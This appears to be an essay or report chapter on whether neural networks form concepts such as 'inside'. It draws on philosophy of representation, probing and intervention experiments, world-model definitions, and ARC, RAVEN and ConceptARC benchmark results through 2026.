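The puzzle's author could have excluded "keep what is red" by putting a blue object in one of the frames. But no choice of examples can exclude every rival rule, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. If that date is tomorrow, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two rules predict different colours for the emeralds miners dig up next week.

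A similar word for the puzzle might be "inred". An object in one of the demonstrations is inred if it is inside the frame, and an object in any other grid is inred if it is red. The rule "keep what is inred" fits the three demonstrations, and it would still fit if there were three hundred, with objects of every colour. A less contrived rule is "keep what is inside the frame in grids up to ten cells wide, and keep what is red in wider grids". If no training grid were wider than ten cells, a network could learn this rule without anyone noticing.

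Goodman argued that a concept's complexity depends on the language, so we can't dismiss "inred" just by calling it needlessly complicated. Suppose "bleen" is the reverse of "grue", so that it applies to things examined before the date if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. The formulas of Chollet and of Legg and Hutter have the same problem, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language.

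Goodman's solution was to prefer terms that people have often used in past predictions, such as "green" rather than "grue". He called these terms entrenched. A network has no history of using words to make predictions, but its design and earlier training have a similar effect because they make some rules easier to learn than others. So whether it learns "inside" or a rival concept depends partly on facts about the network that nobody can work out from the examples.

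### What an internal state stands for

Jerry Fodor raised a related problem about meaning, which he called the disjunction problem. Suppose that certain neurons fire when someone sees a dog, and also when she sees a fox in bad light. We want to say that the neurons mean "dog" and that she mistook the fox for a dog. But if the neurons mean whatever makes them fire, they mean "dog or fox", and she was right both times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that a dog affects the neurons only through an image on the retina. A theory of meaning also has to explain why the neurons stand for the dog and not for the image.

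The same questions arise for a network unit that is active for the framed object in all three demonstrations. On a later grid, the unit is also active for a red object outside the frame. This is an error if the unit stands for being inside, but correct if it stands for being red, or for being inside or red. The unit might also stand for a grey 5 on either side of another digit, which is the network's equivalent of the image on the retina.

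Fred Dretske's answer begins with information. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age because the two vary together, whether or not anyone looks. The usual measure, which Yetman adopts in *Representation in large language models* (2025), is mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose that half the objects in a large set of training grids are inside a frame, and that all of these and no others are red. The unit is active for exactly the objects inside. Checking the unit reduces the uncertainty about whether a given object is inside from 1 bit to zero, so the unit carries 1 bit about position. By the same calculation, it also carries 1 bit about colour. If one in ten of the inside objects were not red and one in ten of the outside objects were, the unit would still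 carry 1 bit about position but only roughly 0.53 bits about colour.

Varying the examples helps, but the unit still carries information about both properties and anything else that varies with them. Information also can't be false. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both convey information, but the thermometer has the function of representing temperature, so it can be wrong.

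Dretske tried to explain how a state acquires such a function. During a learning period, a teacher makes sure that the state comes to respond to dogs and not to foxes or stuffed toys. After that period, any response to a fox is an error. Fodor objected that people never clearly stop learning, and that a badly lit fox on the last day of training would have set off the state too. The pupil may therefore equally have learned "dog or fox". One could rule this out by appealing to what the teacher meant to teach, but the teacher's intentions already have meaning, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) calls Dretske's theory the most sustained attempt to get from information to representation, and finds the difficulty at this step.

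The objection about when learning stops may apply to networks too. Developers usually fix a network's weights before release, which seems to mark the end of learning. But a language model that solves an ARC puzzle picks up the rule from the demonstrations in its prompt, with no change to its weights, so it isn't obvious which period counts as learning. The objection about the fox applies to networks in full. In the framed-object puzzle, no red object appeared outside a frame, so the demonstrations don't show how the unit would have responded to one.

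Ruth Millikan bases meaning on biological function. If some rabbits have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make them freeze, those rabbits survive more often, and their descendants inherit the neurons. In her view, the neurons mean "dog" because responding to dogs helped earlier rabbits survive. Fodor replied that responding to things that look like dogs would have helped just as much. Millikan's defenders answer that dogs eat rabbits and look-alikes don't, so avoiding dogs explains the survival. A critic can reply that, by this reasoning, the neurons mean "predator of a certain kind" rather than "dog".

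In a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, lightning in a swamp accidentally creates Swampman, an exact copy of a human being. On Millikan's original theory, nothing in Swampman's head means anything, because he did not evolve. Networks did not evolve either. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) recommend Shea's version of the theory, in which learning can also give states their functions. On this version, Swampman's states begin to have content once he gets feedback from the world and settles into successful habits, and training could give a network's states content in the same way.

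This theory is more promising for networks because it makes a state's meaning depend on what helped to reduce errors in training, which researchers can often investigate. If the training grids include blue objects inside frames and red ones outside, tracking redness would have made the network's answers worse, so that can't be the state's function. But with only the three demonstrations, tracking position and tracking colour would have helped equally. Nothing favours "inside" over "red" in the way that biting distinguishes dogs from look-alikes. Saying that the outputs were correct because the objects were inside, since the author chose them on that basis, appeals to the author's intentions just as Dretske's account appealed to the teacher's. It may be better to accept that the state has no definite meaning in this case.

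Fodor's own answer was that foxes set off the neurons only because dogs do, and not the other way round. If dogs stopped having this effect, so would foxes. One objection is that an electrode could make the neurons fire whether or not dogs did. This is unusual in brains but easy to arrange in a network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no generally accepted solution.

### Fodor's conditions as tests

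Researchers can still check whether a network's states do some of what concepts are supposed to do, but they have to look inside the network. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) proves that if a network's complete input-output behaviour doesn't determine some fact about its representations, its error score can't determine it either.

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) started from five conditions that Fodor set out in 1998: concepts are mental items that act as causes and effects, they apply to things in the world, they are parts of thoughts and of other concepts, people learn many of them, and different people can share them. Lovering and Pavlick left out learning, because nobody doubts that networks learn, and turned the rest into four tests.

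They made pictures in 18 classes and gave each class an invented name. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge, so a "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with smooth edges. They tested five image networks, three of them already trained on large collections of other pictures. They looked for features such as "horizontal" in each network's activations using probes, which are small classifiers that learn to detect a property from those activations.

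| Test | What the network has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Give the right name when only a defining feature of the picture changes | Passed, with about 98% correct |
| Types | Encode "horizontal" in the same way in every combination, so that a probe that learned it from some classes also finds it in others | Mostly passed, with about 75% correct in the hardest version |
| Modularity | Keep its information about shape and edge when the researchers erase layout from its activity | Mostly passed |
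| Causality | Stop distinguishing layouts in its answers once the researchers have erased layout | All five networks failed |

In another version of the grounding test, Lovering and Pavlick recreated the problem of the red object. They gave each class its own colour in 99% of the training pictures, then tested the networks on pictures in which colour and class varied independently. The three networks with earlier training still named about 75% of the pictures correctly, compared with under 6% for guessing. Even when colour and class matched perfectly in training, these networks classified by shape about half the time. The training pictures gave them no reason to use shape rather than colour, so the preference must have come from what they had learned before, which plays the role that entrenchment plays for Goodman.

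The failure on causality is the most important result. After the researchers erased layout, the probes could no longer find it, but the system still named layouts correctly far more often than chance, so it must have relied on something the probes had missed. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network might store "horizontal ovals" as a separate item, alongside "horizontal" and "oval", and use that item to choose the name. They found some support for this, since the parts became readable in earlier layers than the whole. But the probes and the naming system made different mistakes on individual pictures, which one would not expect if the whole were built from the parts.

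The erasing method may also have been at fault. It removed only the most prominent part of the information that a simple linear classifier could read. When Lovering and Pavlick ran it repeatedly to remove more, the networks got worse at everything. So the experiment shows that a probe can find a feature, and a researcher can remove what the probe found, without removing whatever the system was using, but it doesn't show that these networks lacked concepts.

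### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding's account in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) centers on the difference between containing information and using it. She proposes three criteria for a pattern of activity to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. She uses successful probes as evidence for the first criterion and interventions for the other two. In an intervention, a researcher changes the activity and observes the effect on the output.

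To show that a network uses a piece of information, a researcher erases that information and checks that the network gets worse in the expected way. For example, a language model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the researcher erases only the information that the subject is singular, the two verbs should become about equally likely. If the model instead gives "was" 99%, the lost information doesn't explain the change, and the intervention has probably damaged something else.

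To show misrepresentation, the researcher corrects the activity instead. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone suspects it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. If changing the relevant activity from "verb" to "noun" makes BERT more likely to accept the sentence, the suspicion was probably right. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to a network that judges whether things are the same, which is a relation, like being inside. A state that wrongly marks two inputs as the same can explain the network's wrong final answer.

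Some philosophers doubt that misrepresentation needs a separate criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats such a criterion as redundant, because testing whether a model uses a state already involves switching the state to the wrong value and observing the result. Yetman requires only that a representation make some behaviour reliable, whether or not that behaviour succeeds. For example, someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round is still using the map, even though she reliably gets lost.

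Another limit of Harding's test is that it takes the intended task for granted. Suppose a unit stands for redness in a network that keeps red objects, and the network wrongly keeps a red object that lies outside the frame. Switching the unit off for that object would improve the answer, even though the unit was right about the colour. An account of concepts must still allow for error, because a representation that couldn't be wrong would be no different from a tree ring. But improving an answer by changing a state doesn't show what the state stood for. Harding accepts that when two properties occur together in the training data, it may be indeterminate which of them a network represents.

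### World models

Some AI researchers ask instead whether a network has learned a world model, an internal stand-in for the situation that produced its input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the term a precise definition. A network has a world model if, for every state of the world w,

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

at least to a good approximation. In the framed-object puzzle, w is the grid as its author laid it out. The function α turns the grid into the digits that the network receives, and f₁ is the first part of the network, which turns the digits into activations. The function φ is a simplified description of the grid, such as a list of which objects are inside and which are outside, and g reads this description off the activations.

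If the definition allowed g to be any function, g could find the frame and the objects itself, and the result would show nothing about the network. Li and colleagues therefore require g and φ to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. A common choice for g is a linear function, which multiplies the activations by fixed numbers and adds them up. One option for φ is the class of functions that a person can readily understand.

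They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is learned only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. A model of which cells are red would fail, because each red cell is already a 2 in the input. A model of which objects are inside a frame will usually pass, because it depends on cells all around the object. It would fail if the frame were in the same place in every grid, because a simple function could then pick out the cells within it. Similarly, finding a linear map of facts about countries and their capitals inside a language model doesn't show that the model learned it in this sense, because simple statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough version of that map.

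A world model is emergent if no simple function could read it from the output either. A network that solves the framed-object puzzle would fail this condition, because its output grid contains only the object that was inside. What a probe finds in such a network shouldn't surprise us, but being emergent can't be a condition for having a concept. A child still learns the concept "inside" when a teacher teaches it by asking her to point to the things that are inside.

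Li and colleagues call a world model causal if some aspect of the output depends on it. Their example is a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons indicated whether the review was favourable, and researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable text by fixing that neuron at different values. The model was therefore causal, though incomplete, because the neuron did not determine every character.

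World models can also be local, holding only in a limited range of situations. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems. A local model of what is inside a frame might work for one family of puzzles and be unavailable for any other purpose, so it doesn't meet the generality constraint. Li and colleagues' definition of a world model doesn't require recombination, so a network can have a learned, causal world model without having concepts in Evans's sense.

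### Human concepts and real structure

This leaves open whether a network's concepts have to match human ones. Mitchell asked whether GPT-3 had robust humanlike concepts, and Fodor's condition that different people can share a concept suggests a similar standard. On a more permissive view, a concept only has to track some real structure and help with new cases. Harding expects some of the properties networks represent to be "alien", with no obvious counterpart among existing human concepts.

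One argument for the human standard is that people write the puzzles and decide which answers are right. Claude Sonnet 4's rule about the second smallest of the rarest digits gave the same answer as "middle", but it would fail if the colours changed. People also need to predict how a machine will apply a word to new cases, and they can do this best if its concept applies to the same things as theirs.

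But people don't match one another very closely either, as the arthritis patient and her doctor show. When Lovering and Pavlick gave their picture task to 150 people, the majority chose the official name only 63% of the time, often because people couldn't tell smooth edges from fuzzy ones. The networks did much better, though they had seen a thousand examples of each class and the people only three. Seeing the pictures more accurately than people do would be an odd reason to deny that a network has a concept. Lovering and Pavlick argue that perceptual mistakes don't rule out having a concept either, since someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk still has the concept of a cat.

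Defenders of the permissive view have to explain what counts as real structure, since the objects in the demonstrations really were red. One suggestion is to look for structure that different networks share. Huh and colleagues, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), found that larger and more capable networks are more similar in which inputs they represent as alike, even when they have different designs or learn from different kinds of data. They proposed that the networks are converging on a model of the same underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that this similarity doesn't determine what any state represents, since every network that learns from the three demonstrations might learn redness. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, which controlled for accidental correlations that become more numerous as networks grow. Much of the similarity between networks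 then disappeared, though some similarity in local structure remained.

Each standard suits a different question. If we ask whether a network has the concept of being inside, we are asking about a human concept, so the network's state has to apply to the same things as the human concept across the range of cases in question. The network doesn't have to store the same information as people do, just as the patient and her doctor can share a concept of arthritis while knowing different things about it. If we ask whether the network has formed any concept at all, the concept doesn't have to match a human one, and success on new cases is better evidence than resemblance to people. Clever Hans, for example, had no concept of a sum but may have had a concept of a head coming up.

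### Five criteria

The accounts above give five criteria for judging evidence about concepts. A state represents something if it meets the criteria of information, use and the possibility of error. It is a concept, rather than a detector that works in only one setting, if it also meets the criteria of invariance and recombination. A network that follows the rule "keep what is red" could meet the criteria of information and use as long as every red object is inside a frame, but it would fail on invariance once the colours changed.

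Most of the criteria are matters of degree. No finite set of checks can exclude every rule like "keep what is inred", so anyone who claims that a network has the concept of being inside should specify the range of grids the claim covers.

| Criterion | Definition | Question about the framed object |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Knowing the network's internal state reduces uncertainty about the property | Can a researcher tell from the network's activity which object is inside the frame? |
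| Use | The network's answers depend on the state because of the information it carries | If a researcher erases only the information about which object is inside, does the network stop choosing the right object? |
| Invariance | The state stays the same when only the surface form of the input changes | Is the state the same for a small red object in a grey frame and a large blue object in a green one? |
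| Recombination | The network can combine the state with other concepts, including in ways it has not met before | Can the network also follow "remove what is inside" and "turn what is inside blue"? |
| Possibility of error | The state can be wrong about a particular case, and this can explain a wrong answer | When the network keeps an object outside the frame, has it represented that object as inside, and does correcting the state correct the answer? |

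## What correct answers to new puzzles show

Giving a network new puzzles is the simplest way to look for a concept, because it requires no access to the network's internal activity. But a network can solve some new puzzles without the concept. For example, if the red object moves to another corner of the frame, "keep what is red" still gives the right answer.

### RAVEN's answer choices

RAVEN, a set of puzzles that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, had a shortcut unrelated to the puzzles themselves. Neural networks need many examples to learn from, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that generated 70,000 puzzles in the style of Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing, and the solver picks the missing figure from eight choices. In one puzzle, the shapes gain sides along each row while their size and shade stay the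 same. Odouard and Mitchell (2022) recount in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* that people averaged 84% on the test puzzles and that several networks later did better.

The program generated each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer. Suppose the right answer is a medium grey pentagon, and three of the wrong options differ from it in shape, two in size and two in shade. Then five of the eight options are pentagons, six are medium and six are grey. A solver can find the right answer by taking the most common value of each attribute, without looking at the puzzle. Networks that saw only the eight options during training scored over 90%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

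Other researchers repaired the puzzles by changing how the program made the wrong choices. In a version called I-RAVEN, the program changes one attribute of the right answer to make a second choice, then changes another attribute in copies of both, and then a third in copies of all four. Half of the eight choices are now pentagons and half are, say, squares. Size and shade are also split evenly, so neither value of an attribute is more common than the other. Several networks have since beaten the 84% human score on the repaired versions too, so the flaw can't account for all the earlier success.

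Odouard and Mitchell then checked whether networks that did well on RAVEN had learned the concepts in it. They trained two networks that scored each choice separately and so could not have used the voting trick. They wrote 210 new puzzles about sameness and 80 about progression, which they thought people would find fairly easy. One network solved 89% of ordinary test puzzles, but 62% of the sameness puzzles and 68% of the progression puzzles. The other solved 73%, 49% and 44%. Both could solve a puzzle in which the colour stayed the same along each row, but not one in which each figure was a small shape inside a larger shape of the same kind.

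These scores are still far above guessing, so the networks had learned something about sameness. But their learning was tied to particular attributes, whereas a person who understands "same" can apply it to an attribute nobody has mentioned. Odouard and Mitchell did not test people on the new puzzles, so we have only their judgement that the puzzles were easy.

### How ARC was meant to prevent shortcuts

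Chollet designed ARC to avoid problems like these. A solver has to draw the whole answer grid, so it has no answer choices to compare. A random guess will almost certainly be wrong, since even a ten-by-ten grid in ten colours has 10^100 possible versions. Chollet made the 1,000 puzzles by hand because anyone who worked out the program behind a set of machine-made puzzles could solve all of them. Each puzzle has its own rule and only about three demonstrations, far too few to train a network in the usual way. He also kept 200 puzzles secret so that neither a program nor its developers could prepare for them.

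He warned that ARC might still have shortcuts he hadn't foreseen, and planned public competitions to find them. The winner of the first, in 2020, solved 21% of the hidden puzzles. According to Moskvichev and colleagues, the winning program had 142 grid operations that its author had written by hand, such as picking out the object with the most coloured cells. It searched for a sequence of operations that turned every demonstration input into its output. Nothing in this method favours "inside" over "red" when both fit the demonstrations. The program's author didn't think it brought general intelligence any closer.

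### ARC scores from 2020 to 2026

ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the competitions, calls Chollet's original puzzles ARC-AGI-1. In March 2025 it announced ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to explore to work out the goal and how the game works.

People can do all three, though "people" refers to a different group each time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, says that two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two solved it. Every puzzle is therefore solvable without training, but a typical person might not be able to solve them all.

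Machines have caught up quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By November, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5%, 95.8% and 100%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were within three percentage points of GPT-6.2 on each test.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes each screen of the game to the model and each move back to the game. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models. It kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it condensed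 long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Some news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different tests, because the 7.8% was measured with the Standard harness.

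OpenAI had already complained in July about the Standard harness, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long enough. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing these two settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

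The Standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's, but the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions under which people set the human baseline, since they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A model that loses its reasoning after every move may score low because of poor memory rather than a failure to understand the game. Similarly, Piaget's babies may have failed to search for the toy because they forgot it. ARC Prize now reports both scores, and it holds that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness as well.

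### What saturation establishes

When Chollet introduced ARC, he knew of no machine learning technique that could make real headway on it, but models now can. The puzzles they were scored on are unpublished, and no table could cover every possible puzzle, so the models can't be looking up stored answers and must be working out rules they haven't been told.

In ARC-AGI-3, machines also solve new puzzles with little exploration. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who completed it. Astra, using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. For someone who defines intelligence as efficient learning, this result is more impressive than the score.

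Still, counting moves measures only the experience a model gets during the game, not what it learned before, including any practice on similar puzzles. Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practise for and recommended avoiding tasks for which people could generate new examples at will. But *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) lists several programs that now generate ARC-style puzzles, including one that produces new examples for all 400 of the original training puzzles. AI companies rarely disclose how much of this practice their models have had.

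Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights that the company trained only on ARC data, in about four hours on a single chip. Cognizant reports that the network solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles but only 17% of ARC-AGI-2. So a model can score well on ARC-AGI-1 through practice, without broad knowledge, and a high score there doesn't guarantee success on harder puzzles in the same format.

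When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove a machine was generally intelligent, and it doesn't claim that Astra is. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed goals and always respond to a move in the same way, which is rarely true of situations outside the games.

A near-perfect ARC score also doesn't show which concepts a model has. A higher score makes it less likely that the model relied only on shortcuts, because accidental regularities would have to give the right answer on nearly every puzzle. But the ARC puzzles weren't designed to distinguish each concept from other rules that could give the same answers. A model could use "inside" in some puzzles and a substitute in others, and its overall score wouldn't show this. The rules that models generate to explain their answers sometimes suggest such a mixture.

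### The original ConceptARC results

Moskvichev and colleagues designed ConceptARC for this purpose, with 30 test grids for each of 16 concepts. They gave the puzzles to 415 people, the two best programs from the 2020 competition, and GPT-4. All had three guesses at each grid.

People scored between 83% and 97% on every concept. The winning program scored between 23% and 77%, and GPT-4 between 3% and 33%. On "inside and outside", people got 91%, the winning program 57% and GPT-4 10%. The programs did better here than in the competition because the puzzles were easier, but both scored well below people on every concept.

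People and programs also made different kinds of mistakes. People often gave up or got the size of the grid wrong, but many of their other mistakes showed that they had understood the concept. In one puzzle about copying, a person put the copy in the right place but deleted the original. The winning program's answer to the same puzzle showed no sign of copying. Strict marking counts both answers as wrong, so the scores probably understate how well people grasped the concepts. They may also understate the machines' grasp, since we might not recognize a machine's near miss.

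GPT-4's results were surprising because it had done so well on other tests of analogy. That contrast led to a separate argument about letters.

### Altered alphabets

Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-3 could solve several kinds of analogy problem at least as well as people, with no training on the problems. Some were letter puzzles like those Hofstadter and Mitchell had used. But language models have seen the alphabet in order many times and may have read published letter puzzles. A model could therefore continue a familiar sequence without a general idea of what it means for one thing to come after another.

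Lewis and Mitchell tested this in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) by changing the order of the alphabet. Suppose d and k trade places, so the alphabet runs a b c k e f g h i j d l m and so on. If efg changes to efh, then ijd should change to ijl, because l now follows d. A solver that falls back on the usual alphabet will answer ije. People continued to do well with altered alphabets, while the accuracy of the GPT models dropped sharply. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability was less general than a person's.

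Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles also test counting. To find the next letter in an unfamiliar order, the solver has to track exact positions in a list, and language models were bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people did.

The objection is fair, since a model that loses its place in a list may still understand what "next" means. But the experiment supports it only if the code only did the counting. A model that can write code may also use it to work out other parts of the puzzle, and people managed without code. The dispute concerns models several generations old, so it is weak evidence about current ones. The experiment's method is still useful, because an altered alphabet distinguishes finding the next item in the given sequence from recalling the letter that usually comes next.

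### ConceptARC-100

By 2026 the ConceptARC puzzles had been online for three years, and there were only ten per concept. Mondorf and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates new ones. It builds each puzzle from a layout, a selector that picks which objects to change, and an action that changes them. For instance, the layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle with red dots around and inside it, the selector "whatever is inside the rectangle", and the action "turn it green". Using the selector "whatever is above the reference object" instead produces a puzzle about above and below.

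ConceptARC-100, made with the program, has 100 new puzzles for each of the 16 concepts, or 1,600 in all. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids, so a rule that works only on some grids is more likely to fail on at least one of them.

Chollet had avoided machine-made puzzles, and RAVEN shows the risk of using them, so it matters that these puzzles were checked. A reviewer found that 6.2% of them were inconsistent or ambiguous, and Mondorf and colleagues corrected those. A second review found problems in only four puzzles. A reviewer who didn't know which concept a puzzle was meant to test named the right one 96.75% of the time.

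They then tested eight reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23.2%.

The model got all ten grids right on fewer than a quarter of the puzzles, but it may have understood more of the rules than that. A solver that knows a rule perfectly and draws each grid correctly 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Occasional slips therefore explain some of the gap, but a constant rate of slips can't easily explain the results. If the model had understood 93.2% of the rules and slipped at the same rate on all of them, it would have drawn about 68% of those puzzles' grids correctly and got all ten right on only about 2% of puzzles. The actual figure was more than ten times higher, so the model was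 reliable on some puzzles and erratic on others. On the erratic ones, it may have been following a rule that was only partly right, or the right rule may have been harder to carry out on some grids.

Some concepts were much harder than others. The table compares a few of them with the original ConceptARC results. People and GPT-4 had three guesses for each grid, and Qwen had one.

| Concept | People, original puzzles | GPT-4, original puzzles | Qwen3.5-27B, original puzzles | Qwen3.5-27B, new puzzles |
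|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 94% | 33% | 98% | 83% |
| Above and below | 90% | 23% | 93% | 73% |
| Inside and outside | 91% | 10% | 80% | 58% |
| Order | 83% | 27% | 73% | 40% |
| Same and different | 88% | 17% | 96% | 36% |
| Count | 88% | 13% | 91% | 33% |
| Average of all 16 | 91% | 19% | 87% | 63% |

The three weakest concepts often require comparing or counting objects, while the strongest depend mainly on position. But the fall in "count", from 91% to 33%, may have more to do with drawing the answer than with counting. The original puzzles usually show the count as a separate bar, whereas the new ones show it as coloured bars or stripes on top of the input grid. A model might count the objects correctly but put the stripes in the wrong place. This change in format doesn't explain the slightly larger fall in "same and different".

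Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network called VARC, with about 18 million weights and no earlier training, on the three demonstrations for each of the 1,600 puzzles. It got 17.6% of the test grids right. They suspected that three examples were too few to exclude partial rules and shortcuts, so they trained it again with 24 examples of each puzzle. It then got 77.4% of the same test grids right. It solved all ten test grids for 58.3% of the puzzles, more than any of the reasoning models.

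The puzzles and the design of the network were the same both times, so the extra examples must have made the difference. They presumably ruled out rules that had fitted so far, as a blue object in one of the frames would have done. The comparison with the reasoning models is less fair, because those models had only three demonstrations of each puzzle. VARC also had to train on every puzzle it was tested on, so its score doesn't show that it could use "inside" in a puzzle with a new rule.

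### Contamination

All eight reasoning models did worse on the new puzzles than on the original ones, with their average falling from 54.4% on ConceptARC to 31.2% on ConceptARC-100. One explanation is contamination, meaning that the original puzzles, which have been public since 2023, or something very close to them, were in a model's training data. Mondorf and colleagues say they can't rule this out. They find the gap surprising because they judged the new puzzles to be no harder than the old ones, and perhaps easier.

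Contamination probably does not explain the whole drop in scores. Qwen3.5-27B kept almost three-quarters of its original score on the new puzzles, while Qwen3-8B, an older and smaller model, fell from 13.9% to 4.0%, keeping less than a third. Qwen3-8B had clearly not memorised many of the public puzzles, since it could solve only 13.9% of them, yet it lost a larger share of its score. The new puzzles are therefore probably harder for machines, though not necessarily for people. Scores from human solvers on both sets would help to settle this.

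Contamination can also be partial. A model that has never seen a particular puzzle may have practised on thousands with the same kinds of layout and action. It would then be solving the puzzle rather than recalling the answer, but its success would be weaker evidence that it can apply a concept in unfamiliar settings. Keeping test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on similar puzzles.

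### Accuracy and the five criteria

New puzzles test invariance most directly. If a model keeps choosing the inside object while the colours, sizes and positions change, its answers are invariant to those changes. Qwen3.5-27B's uneven results across ten grids with the same rule suggest that its grasp of many rules was not invariant. But the criterion is about an internal state, which can change even when the answers stay the same. A network might use one mechanism for small frames and another for large ones and still get every grid right.

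Accurate answers are also evidence that a network meets the criteria of information and use, if the puzzles rule out other ways of getting the same answers. When the correct object differs from the others only in being inside, a network can reliably pick it only if it has information about position and uses it. The answers don't show where in the network that information is or whether it is held in a single representation.

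ConceptARC-100 partly tests recombination, because it pairs the same selector with many actions. A model that can recolour, remove and move what is inside seems to have an idea of "inside" that doesn't depend on one rule. This is good evidence only if the combinations are new to the model, so contamination is most damaging here.

Accuracy is least useful for explaining errors, because different mistakes can produce the same wrong answer. If a puzzle requires keeping only the objects inside a frame and a model keeps one that is outside, it may have represented the object as inside, followed the rule "keep what is red", or understood the puzzle but made a mistake in drawing the grid.

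## Asking for the rule and testing its other uses

Researchers have found two ways to learn more about a model's rule than they can from its grids, without looking inside the model. They ask the model to state its rule, or they give it other tasks that anyone who knew the rule should be able to do, such as spotting a mistake in someone else's answer.

### The rules behind the answers

Beger and colleagues gave all 480 ConceptARC test grids to the reasoning models o3 (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) and Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic). Each model had one attempt at each grid and had to state its rule in English along with its answer. For comparison, the researchers used unpublished records from the original ConceptARC experiment, in which people had also described their rules.

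They sorted the rules into three classes. A rule is correct-intended if it fits the demonstrations and uses the idea that the puzzle's author had in mind. It is correct-unintended if it fits the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect if it doesn't fit them. In one puzzle, each demonstration shows several coloured objects, and the top and bottom ones disappear. The solvers gave these rules:

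| Solver | Rule, in shortened form | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Correct-intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions and keep those in between | Correct-intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, smallest first, settle ties by colour number, and remove the first two | Correct-unintended |
| o3 | Remove every object of the smallest size | Incorrect |

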